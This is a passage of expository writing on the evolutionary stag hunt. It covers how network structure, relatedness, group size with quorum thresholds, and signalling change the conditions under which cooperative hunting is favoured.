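Structure can move the threshold as well as the speed. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review results for players who live on a network with k neighbours each. A random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the place in proportion to fitness. Under weak selection and in a large population, the effect of the network on which strategy is more common comes down to one number, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), by which one multiplies the payoffs that each strategy earns against itself. In the stag hunt, cooperation is more common if σ > a + σa, or

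a < (k + 1)/(2k).

The threshold is 5/8 with four neighbours and 3/4 with two, so Miękisz's hunters (a = 0.6) would cooperate with four neighbours. Hauert and Miękisz say such benefits arise because the neighbours of an empty place are usually not neighbours of each other, so cooperators do not help their rivals. But they also report that spatial structure generally favours the risk-dominant strategy in the stag hunt, so the gain depends on the updating rule and on selection being weak.

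Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, treat the question through kinship. Their example is wild chimpanzees that hunt colobus monkeys in groups. Each animal inherits a probability z of hunting, which evolves by small mutations. Their measure of relatedness, κ, lies between −1 and 1 and becomes negative if relatives mostly compete with each other for the same places. A slightly higher z earns its bearer z − a directly. If groupmates carry the same mutation, their extra hunting is worth another z, weighted by κ. Selection therefore pushes z up or down according to the sign of

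(1 + κ)z − a.

If the game contributes little to reproduction, adding up this push from z = 0 to z = 1 shows that hunting is stochastically stable in a large population when a < (1 + κ)/2, which is a < 3/4 when κ = 1/2. Relatedness also makes hunting easier to start. The height of the barrier a population must cross to leave all-D is proportional to a²/(2(1 + κ)), so at κ = 1/2 it is a third lower than among unrelated animals. The wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height times the population size.

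Setting κ = 1/k reproduces the network threshold (k + 1)/(2k), and κ = −1/k gives (k − 1)/(2k), the cutoff for matched rivals with an odd number of partners. Hunting with one's own competitor therefore moves the threshold as much as a relatedness of −1/k.

### Hunts that need more than two

In 2009 Jorge Pacheco, Brian Skyrms and others extended the stag hunt to groups of any size, where the hunt succeeds only if enough members take part. Members who stay out still share in the benefit, so a population can also settle on a mixture of cooperators and defectors. If the population is not much larger than the group, selection can run in the opposite direction from the one it takes in an infinite population.

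A simpler version, in which only participants share the stag, shows how group size affects the thresholds. Let groups of n form at random, and let a hunter who joins earn 1 if at least M members join and 0 otherwise. The condition for cooperators to be the likelier replacers weighs all population mixes equally. Averaged over those mixes, a hunter's n − 1 companions are equally likely to include any number of cooperators from 0 to n − 1. In n − M + 1 of these n cases the hunt succeeds, so the condition in a large population under weak selection is

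a < (n − M + 1)/n.

Giving the early states more weight, as before, yields the condition for selection to favour a lone cooperator:

a < (n − M + 1)(n − M + 2)/(n(n + 1)).

| Hunters needed | Lone cooperator favoured if a is below | Cooperators likelier replacers if a is below | Lone defector favoured if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 of 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/15 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
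| 3 of 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

Requiring everyone makes cooperation fragile, whereas a party of five that can spare two members does better than a pair.

The larger party's advantage does not extend to the waiting time when players copy success and mistakes are rare. No cooperator earns anything until M of them are in the same group, so leaving all-D takes at least M mistakes. At a mistake rate of 0.001, waiting for those mistakes alone takes at least on the order of 10⁹ rounds if the hunt needs three cooperators, and 10⁶ if it needs two.

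Hunters can avoid part of this wait if they find out who is willing to hunt stag before they set off. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) models populations whose members signal to one another until enough are present, as humans, social insects and bacteria do. A hunter who goes out only after enough others have answered gives up fewer hares than one who goes out without knowing whether others will join. The wait is so long because cooperators lose out while they are rare, and with signalling they lose little at that stage if sending signals lowers their payoffs only slightly.
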